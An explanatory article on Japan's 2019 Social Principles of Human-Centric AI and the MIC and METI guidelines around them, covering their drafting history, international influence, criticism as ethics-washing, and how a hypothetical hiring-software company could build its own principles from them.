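# Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019) and the Ministry Guidelines Built Around Them

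## Who wrote Japan's AI principles, 2016 to 2022

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the Japanese government adopted on 29 March 2019, are a short statement of three values and seven principles for artificial intelligence. They have no legal force. The Social Principles expect companies that develop or operate AI to write their own principles in the same spirit, but do not specify what those should contain. Companies had to look for that detail in guidelines from two ministries, one of which had started writing well before the Social Principles existed. In 2024 the two ministries merged their guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, and the Social Principles remained in place as the higher-level document.

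### Three bodies and four texts

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across Japan's ministries, oversaw the principles for the whole government. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications and information networks, wrote the first guidelines and handled most of the early international discussion. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) came last, with guidance on how firms put principles into practice. 上河辺 describes the same division of work in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a 2023 review for the Japanese digital-economy foundation JIPDEC.

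MIC worked through an expert panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議). Its members came from universities and business, and government agencies, national research institutes and industry groups sent observers. The panel's name reflects MIC's interest in AI systems that connect to one another over the internet, where a benefit or a fault in one country can immediately reach another. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation for MIC, concluded that the discussion had to be international. This focus on networks is why a telecommunications ministry was writing about AI ethics, and why it took its first draft to a foreign audience.

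The four texts have similar names and are easy to mix up:

| Text | Issued by | Date | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D Guidelines (draft) | MIC's Conference | 28 July 2017 | AI developers |
| Social Principles | Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body in the Cabinet | 29 March 2019 | Society, above all lawmakers and public administration |
| AI Utilization Guidelines | MIC's Conference | 9 August 2019 | AI service providers, business users, data providers |
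| Governance Guidelines | METI study group | July 2021; version 1.1 in January 2022 | AI system developers, AI system operators, data businesses |

All four are soft law, meaning official guidance with no legal obligation or penalty behind it. The Conference says in a footnote to the AI Utilization Guidelines, AIネットワーク社会推進会議's *AI利活用ガイドライン* (2019), that nobody should apply the text to the letter like a statute, because it only collects steps that users of AI can reasonably take voluntarily. Ordinary law still applies. The Conference notes in another footnote that readers in Japan must comply with the personal information protection act before turning to any privacy principle.

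Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for the society it wants to build after the information society, which it counts as the fourth. The Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, which drafted the Social Principles, defined it as a sustainable, human-centric society that uses AI, connected devices and robotics to create new value, and in which a wide range of people can pursue their own well-being while respecting that of others. This broad policy slogan explains why the Social Principles have as much to do with schools, industry and public institutions as with software.

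### Takamatsu, April 2016

On 29 and 30 April 2016, Japan hosted the G7's information and communications technology ministers in Takamatsu, their first such meeting in about twenty years. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister in charge of MIC, brought a one-page handout, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It listed eight principles for people who research and develop networked AI: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. MIC drew on existing privacy and security guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. This makes some later claims about Japanese influence harder to judge.

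The other ministers agreed to rather less than later Japanese accounts suggest. According to Tsuchiya's slides, the participating countries agreed to Takaichi's proposal. In the preface to the AI Utilization Guidelines, the Conference went further and wrote that the ministers had agreed to keep working, with the OECD's help, towards a set of AI development principles and a guideline to explain them. However, the joint declaration of the G7 (2016) mentions AI in only one of its 34 paragraphs, in a list with big data, 5G, robotics and the Internet of Things. In that paragraph, the ministers promised to encourage research and to take account of the wider social and economic effects. They did not adopt any AI principles or set out a plan to write them.

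Records made at the time match the declaration more closely than the later accounts do. In its press release, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), MIC wrote that ministers "agreed" on the Internet of Things and on the free flow of data, but that on AI "Japan proposed". Takaichi told reporters after the first day that her call for further discussion had general support, according to The Japan Times' *Japan pushes basic AI rules G 7 tech meeting* (2016). At the closing press conference, she called on the G7 to lead the development of AI principles, but she was giving her impressions as chair (MIC's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*, 2016). Guidelines for AI research and development came up separately, among the things Japan itself would work on. The British, EU, Italian, American and German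 delegates who spoke next did not mention AI principles.

So Takaichi left Takamatsu with goodwill for more talk, and probably not with a mandate.

### MIC writes first

In June 2016 an MIC study group named principles for research and development as the first task for the future, and on 31 October MIC reorganised the group into the Conference. The Conference asked the public for comments around the new year, MIC held an international symposium at the University of Tokyo in March 2017, and a second round of comments followed in June and July. On 28 July 2017 the Conference published the AI R&D Guidelines, with nine principles. Eight have the same names as the principles in the Takamatsu handout. The ninth, collaboration, is what one would expect from a network ministry. Under it, developers should consider whether their systems can connect and work with other systems.

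The full title describes the text as a draft "for International Discussions", and the Conference was still calling it a draft two years later.

On 17 July 2018 the Conference published a second text, ten draft principles for the use of AI. It explained that an AI system that learns from data can go on changing its outputs, and even its own program, after the developer has handed it over, so the people who run and use it have to take care as well as its developers.

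When the Cabinet Office's council first met, in May 2018, MIC's AI R&D Guidelines for developers were already nine months old, and its draft for users was two months from publication. The government adopted the Social Principles twenty months after the AI R&D Guidelines appeared. MIC therefore cannot have written the AI R&D Guidelines to explain the Social Principles, and gave them that role only afterwards. AIネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書 2019（案）* (2019), the draft of the Conference's 2019 report, describes the Social Principles as the higher-level text and both of the Conference's own guidelines as reference works for companies writing their own principles. That role partly fits the AI Utilization Guidelines, because their ten principles came before the Social Principles but the Conference finished the commentary on them after March 2019.

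A section of the July 2026 white paper from MIC (総務省), *人間とAIの健全な協働に向けて*, still lists the eight principles of 2016 first and the Social Principles second.

### The Cabinet Office council

Six bodies set up the Review Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI: the Cabinet Office, MIC, METI, and the ministries responsible for education and science, for health and labour, and for land and transport. METI was therefore involved from the start, even though it published no guidelines of its own until 2021. The Review Council was to draw up a single set of principles for the whole government and to give Japan something to bring to discussions at the G7 and the OECD.

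The review council that drafted the principles met eight times between 8 May and 13 December 2018, under the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council. It presented a draft on 27 December, and a public consultation followed. On 15 February 2019 the government replaced it with the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, which dropped the word "Review" from its name and sat under a newer body, the AI Strategy Expert Meeting. Under its founding document, the new council examines the principles and proposes them to the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, and the Cabinet Office does the secretarial work with help from the ministries.

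The Promotion Council adopted the Social Principles on 29 March 2019. It normally coordinates the government's high-level councils on science, information technology, intellectual property, health, space and the oceans. In June 2019 it also adopted the government's AI Strategy 2019, a plan for education, research and industry that incorporates the values of the Social Principles. A ministry's expert panel has no comparable standing, so the Social Principles outrank the ministry guidelines, although none of these texts is binding.

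On paper the Cabinet Office and MIC ran separate operations. In practice some of the same people sat in both rooms. The Council had 25 members, and at least four of them also belonged to MIC's Conference:

- Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both.
- Susumu Hirano, dean of the policy studies graduate school at Chuo University, was an ordinary member of the Council. At MIC he was one of the Conference's executive members and chaired its AI governance study group, which from October 2018 turned the ten draft principles into the AI Utilization Guidelines.
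- Koichi Hori, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, was also an executive member of the Conference and a member of the Council.
- Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, was vice-chair of the Council and a member of the Conference. He also led the AI task force of Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, which published an AI strategy of its own in February 2019 and discussed MIC's two drafts in it.

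The other seats went mostly to academics, research institutes and large companies such as Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and NTT Data. The remaining members included a lawyer and a representative of the Japan Medical Association. Because the two panels shared members, it is very unlikely that either was unaware of the other's work. However, the shared membership does not show who wrote which sentence, and the panels produced different lists of principles.

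### The OECD and the G20

Sudoh and Hirano also served together on a third body, as participants from Japan in the expert group that the OECD convened in September 2018 to draft a recommendation on AI. The group met four times and finalized its draft on 9 February 2019. A week earlier, members of Hirano's study group had discussed the text with OECD staff at a workshop in Tokyo. An OECD committee approved the draft in mid-March, and ministers adopted the OECD Recommendation on 22 May. According to the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019), the OECD's 36 member countries and six partner countries signed up.

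The G20 followed within weeks, with Japan as chair. Its trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June and agreed the non-binding G20 AI Principles, which the leaders welcomed in Osaka at the end of the month. 上河辺 notes that the Cabinet Office put the Social Principles forward to the G20 that year, but the text the ministers attached to their statement came from the OECD Recommendation. Any Japanese content in the G20 principles came mostly through the OECD text.

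In the AI Utilization Guidelines, the Conference wrote that Japan's experts had explained the Social Principles, both MIC drafts and the debates behind them to the OECD group, and had made a "great contribution" to the first draft of the OECD Recommendation. It said the Recommendation was therefore consistent with the Japanese texts, and it credited Japanese leadership for the growing international consensus on AI principles. These are claims by an interested party. The Conference had the same chairman as the Cabinet Office's council, and its members included two of the OECD experts.

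Some of this is accurate, including that the experts were present and that the workshop took place. Evidence from outside the Japanese government, reproduced in Tsuchiya's slides, also supports the claim that Japan put the subject on the agenda early. When the G7 ministers met again in Turin in September 2017, they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate and named the AI R&D Guidelines as an example of the work that followed.

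The evidence that the texts agree because Japan took part is much weaker. The OECD's experts had finished their draft seven weeks before the Japanese government adopted the Social Principles, so they can only have heard about a draft of them. MIC had modelled its first eight principles on OECD guidelines, so some of the likeness may come from the OECD's own earlier ideas. "Human-centred" language also predates the Cabinet Office's council. A human-centred society was already the first of the basic philosophies in MIC's 2017 draft, and the G7 ministers in Turin wrote of "human-centric A.I." eight months before the council first met. By early 2019 the European Commission's expert group, the engineers' association IEEE and others had texts on many of the same themes. Japan was an early and active participant, but the Japanese documents cannot show whether the Recommendation would have looked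 any different without it.

### From principles to practice, 2019 to 2022

With the OECD and the G20 in agreement, the Conference regarded the debate over what the principles should be as nearly settled and turned to how to put them into practice. Its AI Utilization Guidelines of 9 August 2019 restated the ten principles for those who provide or use AI and added a long commentary on what to do about each.

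METI addressed the same question from an industry perspective, running a study group on putting AI to use in society from June 2020 to March 2021. In June 2021 it set up another group on how to put AI principles into practice, which published version 1.0 of the Governance Guidelines in July 2021 and version 1.1 in January 2022. MIC's Conference continued its own work, and on 25 July 2022 it issued another annual report, *Report 2022*, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" introduction of AI into society.

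The two ministries grouped their readers differently. MIC wrote one set of guidelines for service providers, business users and data suppliers, and a separate draft for developers. METI addressed developers, operators and data businesses together. A firm that built an AI service and sold it to other companies was in the intended audience for all three guidelines.

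## What the Social Principles ask, and of whom

Most of the Social Principles is about society rather than technology. The Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI put the three values first, then a description of the society that would live by them, then the seven principles (section 4.1). It ended with a very short passage on companies' own principles (section 4.2).

### Three values and an "AI-Ready Society"

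Under the first value, dignity, people should not become overly dependent on AI, and nobody should use it to control human behaviour for the sake of efficiency. AI should be a tool that helps people do more creative and challenging work. Diversity and inclusion means that people with different backgrounds and ways of thinking can pursue their own well-being, and that society creates something new by including them. Under sustainability, the council hoped for a succession of new businesses that would reduce social disparities and help address climate change. It said Japan, as a country strong in science and technology, had an obligation to contribute.

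The council then described an "AI-Ready Society", meaning a society that has adapted itself to the use of AI. Five things have to change, and the council called them equally important:

- People should understand what AI is good and bad at. They should also recognise bias in data, whether it comes from statistics, from social conditions or from malicious users.
- Health care, finance, transport and other social systems should adapt as AI develops, and share an infrastructure for data.
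- Industry should compete fairly, offer flexible work and invest in startups.
- Researchers, companies and the public should have secure access to data in a form that AI can analyse.
- Government, business, universities and the public should settle questions of governance together, and listen to people who struggle to make themselves heard. Law is one means, and voluntary action by industry is another.

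The Social Principles put much of the work of adapting on society. But the council wrote that humans must answer the question "What are we using AI for?", no matter how much of the processing they hand to machines.

### The seven principles

The minutes of the council's meetings explain much of the wording. Maruyama (2023), in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, ran a quantitative text analysis on the minutes of the eight sessions held in 2018, using each session's topics to trace how the principles developed. That method suits the broad course of a discussion, but the reason for a particular phrase is easier to find in the minutes of the last session, the Cabinet Office's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), in which members went through a draft chapter by chapter.

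The human-centric principle contains the firmest rule in the document. Whoever is using AI, its use must not infringe the fundamental human rights guaranteed by "the Constitution and international standards". An earlier draft named the Constitution of Japan. Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair, pointed out that this constitution is almost impossible to amend, so the principle might become outdated if the idea of human rights widened. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, preferred not to mention any constitution, because a repressive state could cite its own. Takehiro Ohya, a law professor, suggested the final wording. He said a Canadian would take it to mean the Canadian constitution, and international agreements would cover the rest.

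The same principle requires people to decide for themselves how to use AI. Those who develop, supply and use AI share responsibility for the consequences "depending on the nature of the problem", but the council did not say how to divide that responsibility. These groups should also make systems easy to use, so that people with little technical knowledge can benefit.

The principle of education and literacy gives responsibilities to more groups than any other. Policy makers and managers of AI businesses must understand AI accurately and know how to use it ethically. Users need a general understanding of AI. Developers need to know the technology, as well as some business models, social science and ethics. Everyone, from early childhood to old age, should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, and companies and citizens should help so that the work does not fall only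 on officials and teachers.

Privacy protection applies to anyone who handles personal data, including the government. AI that uses such data should have mechanisms to keep it accurate and to give individuals a substantial part in managing their own privacy. More sensitive data should get more protection, with the strongest for medical history and criminal records. The December draft made this a "must" for every AI system that used personal data. Fukuoka asked what that would mean for targeted advertising. Two weeks later, in the draft for public comment, the council changed "must" to "should" and limited the demand to the parts of the data that bear on privacy.

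Under the principle of security, society as a whole has to study and manage the risks of AI and avoid depending on one or a few types of AI. The Cabinet Office explained in its table of replies to public comments, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する対応（案）* (2019), that a variety of systems copes better with an attack or an accident.

It is harder to tell who is responsible for fair competition. A country where AI resources are concentrated must not use its position to collect data unfairly or infringe another country's sovereignty, and a dominant company must not use its position to collect data or compete unfairly. AI should not unfairly concentrate wealth and influence among a few. But the council phrased the first two demands as "we must not have a society where" such things happen, and did not say who should prevent them. Fukuoka, who drafted this principle, told the other members that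 he had worded it carefully to avoid criticism.

The sixth principle, on fairness, accountability and transparency, gave companies the most to worry about. AI must not discriminate without justification on grounds such as race, gender, age or religion. People should get an explanation suited to the case, covering the fact that AI is in use, where its data comes from, and what its operators do to make sure the results are appropriate. There should also be open dialogue where necessary, and some mechanism to ensure trust in AI and its data.

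An earlier version required data to be as complete and fair as possible. Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan said that hardly any ordinary company could build an AI system under that rule. Yutaka Kidawara, whose research institute worked on speech recognition, feared that a system that handled one dialect would have to handle them all. These objections led to the odd phrase "Under AI's design concept", which ties fairness to what a system is meant to do. Members also dropped a requirement to explain how a system operates, which several thought impossible to meet in terms people would understand.

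The last principle, innovation, mostly concerns universities, research institutes and companies, which should collaborate as equals and let staff move between them. It also covers shared computing resources, the use of data across borders, and better methods for testing AI. The council also wrote that the government "must proceed with regulatory reforms" to remove obstacles in all related fields. This is the only duty in the seven principles that falls on the government alone, although the text is aimed above all at the state.

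### Section 4.1 for society, section 4.2 for companies

All seven principles are in section 4.1. The council meant them for society, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies", and for cooperation between countries. Section 4.2, for developers and operators, has only two short paragraphs. In the first, the council told them to establish and comply with their own principles, based on the three values and the seven principles. In the second, it called for a quick international consensus on such principles, in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". The council set no deadline and did not require companies to show their principles to anyone.

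The division is less clean than the headings suggest, because several demands in section 4.1 plainly concern companies. A developer who dismissed the sixth principle as meant only for legislators would misunderstand it. Formally, though, the principle applies to developers through section 4.2, as material for their companies' own rules.

The 13 December draft of Section 4.2 listed six sample principles for development and use. Kitano argued that the social principles already contained nearly all the ideas developers needed, so it might be better for developers to write their own principles within that framework. The draft for public comment omitted the six examples.

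Some companies wanted more, including IBM Japan, which asked for security guidelines that firms could use as a benchmark, since some measures are technically difficult and firms must also consider cost. The Cabinet Office replied that the government, companies and industry bodies should look into it later. It referred ten other points to the national AI strategy, which was still in preparation. One was IBM's question about how to identify suppliers of trustworthy AI and what the state should do about other suppliers.

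### Leaving AI undefined

The council applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general" rather than define AI, explaining that researchers do not agree on a definition and that AI is usually one part of a larger system. Kitano had warned in December that a strict definition would start a fruitless argument over what counts as AI, and that anything outside the definition would escape the principles.

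There was also a technical reason for the broad description. According to Hiroshi Nakagawa, a member from the research institute RIKEN, an early version focused on systems that learn from data and change themselves. Other members objected that this left out programs such as those that master Go by playing against themselves. A broad description would also last longer as the technology changed.

Almost any large computer system might qualify as AI under the council's description. The council first wrote of complex systems that include AI technology, but two sentences later it treated AI as complex systems in general, a much larger category. Fujitsu, the Japanese Bankers Association and others asked for something more specific. A research institute on information law noted that some sentences stopped making sense if one replaced "AI" with the council's description. Urakawa proposed borrowing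 from the European Commission's expert group, which defined AI by its "intelligent behaviour". The council answered in the final text that this expression was also vague, and added a longer explanation without narrowing the scope.

The Social Principles do not define AI precisely. This does little harm in a statement of values, since nobody faces a penalty for getting the definition wrong. But a legislator could not use the Principles to decide which systems a law should cover, and a company would have to decide for itself what counts as AI. MIC's panel did define AI in its own guidelines.

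### What industry asked for, and what it got

The public consultation ran from 15 January to 14 February 2019 and drew 115 comments, 92 of them from ten organisations. Most of the organisations supported the principles in general. The most persistent requests came from BSA, which represents software companies, and from the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA). Members discussed the replies on 28 February, as recorded in the Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), and left the last decisions to the chair and vice-chair. Comparing the requests with the final text gives a mixed result:

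| Request | From | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| State that not all AI increases privacy risks | BSA | Added |
| Make clear that a concentration of AI resources is not wrong in itself | JEITA | Changed as requested |
| Replace the demand for explanations with an assessment of what level is appropriate | BSA | Demand kept, now "depending on the application" |
| Support the free transfer of data across borders | BSA, Intel | Use of data across borders, with no promise of free transfer |
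| Tone down the warning that AI cannot always cope with rare events and attacks | BSA | Warning kept |
| Publish non-secret government data in machine-readable form | BSA | Left out |
| Leave room for people to intervene in automated systems | JEITA | Left out |

Cabinet Office staff had already drafted a milder version of the warning about attacks. Tomoyuki Higuchi, a statistician, objected that this version would play down AI's weaknesses and encourage people to use AI beyond its abilities, and Kitano agreed. Nakagawa pointed out that Japanese law does not allow personal data to flow freely to other countries. Kitano thought the proposed sentence on government data had no limits and that the council could not commit the government to it.

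JEITA's request for human intervention is the most interesting case, because an industry association was asking for a stronger safeguard. The European Union's draft guidelines had a similar idea, and the staff had prepared a clause, but the council rejected it. Koichi Hori said that in research on avoiding aircraft collisions, AI often did better than people. Kitano argued that where an AI system is reliably better, involving a person could lead to deaths. Nakagawa saw a cultural difference between Europeans, who treated AI as a tool under full human control, and the Japanese, who would rather work alongside it. Kitano's argument is good for systems of proven quality but weaker for the many that have not been tested as thoroughly, and JEITA had asked only for the possibility of human intervention where appropriate. MIC's panel included that possibility in its AI Utilization Guidelines a few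 months later.

### The charge of ethics-washing

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (Wright, 2023) concludes that Japan's approach was "ethics-washing on a national scale", based on official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviews with three members of the committees that wrote the principles. Ethics-washing means adopting ethical principles for show, often to put off regulation. Wright argues that the principles are general, hardly define their key terms, lack enforcement, and do more for Japan's reputation than to change what industry does. Wright also argues that they require society to get ready for AI rather than the other way round, and that their attention to future technology distracts from existing discrimination.

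Wright cites Arisa Ema, a council member, who counted that only 13.8% of the people who created the Social Principles were women. In an interview, one council member described a proposal to prohibit military AI, in line with Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, which renounces war. Other members hesitated because the subject was so political, and the council dropped the idea to keep an international consensus possible. The interviewed member called the result a balancing act that had to be acceptable to both the United States and China.

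Some of Wright's claims are better supported than others. The story about military AI comes from a single interviewee. Wright also describes the Social Principles as essentially a consolidation of MIC's two texts, which overstates the similarity, since MIC's principles do not include education, fair competition or innovation. The council did write about present harms, including biased data, discrimination and people whom technology leaves behind, but it gave nobody the task of finding or correcting them. Wright is plainly right about enforcement. The Social Principles have no checklist for putting them into practice. The Cabinet Office's own staff noticed that the EU draft had one and suggested that Japan could learn from it.

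The government had reasons to avoid binding rules. In November 2018 a front-page report in the Nikkei newspaper said the principles would require accountability from companies and lead to legislation, which prompted worried enquiries. Osamu Sudoh, the chair, told the December meeting that neither he nor the government had any such plan. The aim was to develop best practice without binding anyone, and he thought it realistic to put the use of AI ahead of regulation. Soft law also made agreement easier, because people with opposing views could sign an abstract, voluntary text. A drafter of MIC's principles told Wright that some computer scientists believed humans would be unable to control AI in future, while legal scholars insisted that humans must control it.

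The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* goes further than earlier defences and rejects the description "hands-off", arguing that social accountability and cooperation between government and industry make voluntary rules effective in Japan. That may well be true, but the Social Principles provide no way to check it. Companies do not have to report anything, and when the information-law institute asked when the text would be revised, the Cabinet Office replied that it would review the principles as circumstances required. The minutes show people arguing seriously over the wording, so "washing" is probably an unfair description of their motives. Whether the result deserves the label depends on what companies wrote under section 4.2 and how much the ministries helped them.

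## How a company was to write its own principles from these texts

Within five months, MIC offered companies help with section 4.2 of the Social Principles, which expects developers and businesses to write their own R&D and Utilization Principles. In the preface to the AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019, the Conference toward AI Network Society concluded that they would need a concrete commentary to consult. It presented the guidelines as that commentary, mainly for companies that provide AI services or use AI in their work. It also recommended reading them with the AI R&D Guidelines, because the line between developing AI and using it is not always clear.

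### MIC's two lists

- **AI R&D Guidelines, nine principles:** collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance, accountability.
- **AI Utilization Guidelines, ten principles:** proper utilization, data quality, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, human dignity and individual autonomy, fairness, transparency, accountability.

The principle of controllability means that developers test a system beforehand and that people, or other AI systems they trust, can supervise it. User assistance means that developers should make a system easy to operate and give its users real choices. Proper utilization means using AI within suitable limits, with a sensible division of work between people and machines.

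The seven Social Principles and the two MIC lists together gave a company 26 principles to work from. They cover fewer than 26 subjects, because six headings are the same in both MIC lists, and privacy and security appear in all three texts.

### Finding the company's roles

A hypothetical company makes software that scores job applications. It sells the tool to other employers as an online service and also uses it in its own personnel department.

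The company first has to know whether the texts apply to its tool. The Social Principles cover "highly complex information systems in general", which probably includes a screening tool however it works. The Conference defined AI more specifically, as software that can change its own outputs or program during use, by learning from data or in similar ways, and any system that contains such software. It also limited the guidelines to systems that can connect to a network.

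The Conference gave machine-learning software as an example, so this definition covers a tool that learns from past hiring decisions but not one that scores applicants with a formula someone wrote by hand, even though both can reject the same applicants for equally bad reasons. The definition suits MIC's concern with systems that keep changing after the developer hands them over. But it would mislead a company that copied it into its own principles, so the broader description is safer for that purpose.

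Next, the company works out its roles. The invented company has all four that matter here:

- It is a developer, because it researches and builds the tool.
- It is an AI service provider, because it supplies the tool to other employers. Supplying updates or further training also counts.
- It is a business user, because it screens its own applicants.
- It is a data provider if it uses its own hiring records to train the tool that its customers use.

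In a footnote, the Conference says that a company that develops an AI service and also uses it in its own business is both a developer and a business user, and should read the two MIC texts together.

The customers are also business users. If they only log in and read the scores, the Conference toward AI Network Society expects less care from them than from a company that runs the system, but they should promptly ask the provider to act when something goes wrong. The applicants are "third parties", people whose rights or interests are affected by AI that someone else uses. The Conference's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) classed a person applying for a loan from a bank that used AI as an "indirect user", a category the Conference dropped in 2019.

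### Choosing the principles that fit

A company was to choose the utilization principles that fit its field, the purpose of its system and the social setting. The Conference did not expect every user of AI to follow all ten. For each principle it chose, the company was to read the commentary and decide what to do and how far to go.

The invented company can fairly easily set aside MIC's safety principle. It covers harm to life, body or property through actuators, the motors and other parts a machine uses to act on its surroundings, and a screening tool has no actuators. The collaboration principle matters only if the tool exchanges data with other AI systems, and the other eight principles all apply.

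Nobody checks how a company uses this freedom, so a less careful one could decide that fairness did not fit its purpose either. The Social Principles are stricter, since section 4.2 makes no provision for leaving out any of the values or principles. The sensible way to combine the texts is to treat the seven principles as a minimum and use MIC's lists for detail.

### Fairness

The Social Principles combine fairness, accountability and transparency in their sixth principle and give no method for checking whether a system discriminates.

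The AI R&D Guidelines give developers little more guidance on fairness. They cover it in one point under ethics, which is that developers should take the necessary measures to prevent unfair discrimination that results from prejudice in the training data.

The AI Utilization Guidelines have a separate principle of fairness and cover it in much more detail. Providers, business users and data providers should check whether their data accurately represents the population it comes from and whether it contains social bias. They should also pay attention to the learning algorithm, because machine learning tends to favour the majority and reflect minorities poorly. If most of the invented company's past hires were men from a few universities, a tool trained on those records could learn to prefer similar candidates.

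The Conference toward AI Network Society warned that fairness can be measured in several ways, including between groups and between individuals. The 2018 draft had mentioned only individuals. In the English overview of its 2019 report, the Conference suggested that providers remove bias from the data and from the people who label it, decide what has to be fair, and design an algorithm to match. It also noted that removing bias can make a system less accurate, and that gathering enough data to represent everyone can raise concerns about privacy and security. The company has to settle these trade-offs for itself.

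The texts place fairness differently partly because they have different audiences, but the difference could still mislead a company. MIC addressed its fairness principle to providers, business users and data providers, but not to developers, who often choose the data and the algorithm. A company that only developed screening software, and read only the text for developers, might think bias is a minor issue. The invented company avoids this mistake because it has several roles.

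### Human judgement

Under the human-centric principle, people must decide for themselves how to use AI, but the council did not require a person to review each result. The closest principle in the AI R&D Guidelines is controllability, which covers testing before release, experiments in a closed environment, and supervision while the system runs.

The AI Utilization Guidelines deal with individual decisions. Where it is necessary and possible, a person should decide whether to use the AI's judgement and how. The Conference had suggested some criteria in its 2018 draft:

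- what rights and interests are at stake, and what the people affected want
- how reliable the AI is compared with a person
- how much time there is for a person to decide
- how capable the users are likely to be

For the invented company, these factors support human review. A job matters a great deal to an applicant, a recruiter usually has days to decide, and judging applications is a recruiter's work. Only reliability could justify skipping human review, and the company would need evidence for that.

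The Conference also saw that human review can become a formality. A recruiter with a thousand ranked applications may rarely disagree with the ranking. It therefore recommended deciding in advance which points a person must judge, using explanations from the AI. It also suggested checking results with a second AI system, or making small changes to the input to see how the output changes. The invented company could change only an applicant's age and see whether the score changed.

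The Conference also warned about profiling, the use of data to assess or predict things about a person. In 2018 it named recruitment as a field in which profiling called for care, and put the point under privacy. In 2019 it moved the point to human dignity and individual autonomy and no longer named particular fields, so a recruitment company would find the older draft more helpful.

In a table comparing AI guidelines, the Conference placed the human-centric principle, controllability and human intervention in the same row. The first is about choosing how to use AI, the second about keeping a system under control, and the third about reviewing a decision about a person. A company that treated them as equivalent might think a stop button was enough to satisfy all three. This is one of the more misleading matches, although the AI Utilization Guidelines are clear enough when read by themselves.

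### Accountability

The English translations use "accountability" throughout, but the Japanese texts use two different terms. The heading of the sixth principle in the Japanese Social Principles uses 説明責任 (*setsumei sekinin*), literally a responsibility to explain. In the text under that heading, the council added アカウンタビリティ, the English word in Japanese script, in brackets. MIC used only アカウンタビリティ in both of its lists.

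The choice of word affects what a rejected applicant could expect. The sixth principle mentions explanations, dialogue and a mechanism for trust. In a footnote to the AI Utilization Guidelines, the Conference defined accountability as being able to identify who is responsible, explain what a judgement means and the reasons for it, and pay damages or other compensation where necessary. The aim is for the person affected to be understanding of the outcome. The corresponding principle for developers is mostly about information: telling users about a system's technical features, listening to stakeholders, and cooperating with service providers.

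The texts' different audiences do not explain this mismatch well. Under the human-centric principle, the council wrote that those involved should share responsibility for the results of AI, so the Social Principles do include the idea of answering for harm. But a company that wrote its accountability principle from 説明責任 alone could easily promise explanations and forget about putting things right. MIC's version is better for applicants, but its commentary does not specify when compensation is due or how much, so ordinary law would have to settle that.

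The two texts also differ on telling people that AI is in use. Under MIC's accountability principle, a company should publish a policy on its use of AI if the AI's judgements directly affect consumers or third parties, and should actively notify them if the effect on their rights could be serious. If the invented company let the tool reject applicants automatically, it would have to tell them. But the Conference made an exception for AI that only supplies analysis, or drafts a decision that a person actually makes. In those cases, publishing a policy is desirable but not always required.

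The Social Principles contain no such exception, and they list the fact that AI is in use first among the things to explain. Under MIC's exception, a company could use a tool that ranks every applicant without disclosing it, as long as a recruiter made the final choice. In that case the company should follow the Social Principles, especially because it is hard to prove that the recruiter's review is more than a formality.

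### Fixing measures for each phase

The last step is to decide when to do all this. The Conference divided the work of a company that runs its own AI into five phases. For the invented company, they might look like this:

| Phase | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Planning | Write down what the tool is for, what data it needs and which points recruiters must judge |
| Building the AI | Check past hiring records for bias, choose a measure of fairness, set a minimum accuracy, make scores explainable |
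| Building it into a system | Record inputs and scores, show recruiters the reasons for a score, test the tool with other software |
| Deployment | Tell customers what the tool can and cannot do, publish the policy on its use |
| Operation | Monitor accuracy, retrain or stop the tool if necessary, answer applicants' questions, announce changes |

The minimum accuracy comes from the commentary on data quality, in which the Conference recommended setting a standard in advance, taking into account how often the tool might violate people's rights, how badly, and what it would cost to keep it accurate. If accuracy falls below the standard, the company should retrain the tool. An appendix to the AI Utilization Guidelines lists what a provider should tell its customers, preferably before they start using the AI. The list includes suitable uses, benefits and risks, and how customers can regularly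 check that they are using the AI properly.

In the Conference's timetable, fairness, human judgement and accountability apply in every phase from building onwards, but explainability applies only in the building phase. An employer can do little to add explainability after buying a finished tool, so it should ask about explanations beforehand. The timetable has no column for planning, which is odd because that is when a company decides what its AI is for.

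The phases are only a typical case. The Conference expected companies that develop and operate software at the same time to adapt them.

### What matches and what does not

The Conference's table compares nine Japanese and foreign documents by the values they cover. It would have saved a company much of the work of matching the three lists. The mid-2019 version has no row for fair competition or innovation, so the last two lines below come from the lists of principles themselves.

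| Subject | Social Principles | AI R&D Guidelines | AI Utilization Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Part of a combined principle | Part of ethics | Separate principle |
| Human judgement | Part of the human-centric principle | Part of controllability | Part of proper utilization and of fairness |
| Accountability | Part of a combined principle | Separate principle | Separate principle |
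| Safety | Part of security | Separate principle | Separate principle |
| Data quality | No match | No match | Separate principle |
| Education | Separate principle | No match | Part of proper utilization |
| Collaboration between AI systems | No match | Separate principle | Separate principle |
| Fair competition | Separate principle | None | None |
| Innovation | Separate principle | None | None |

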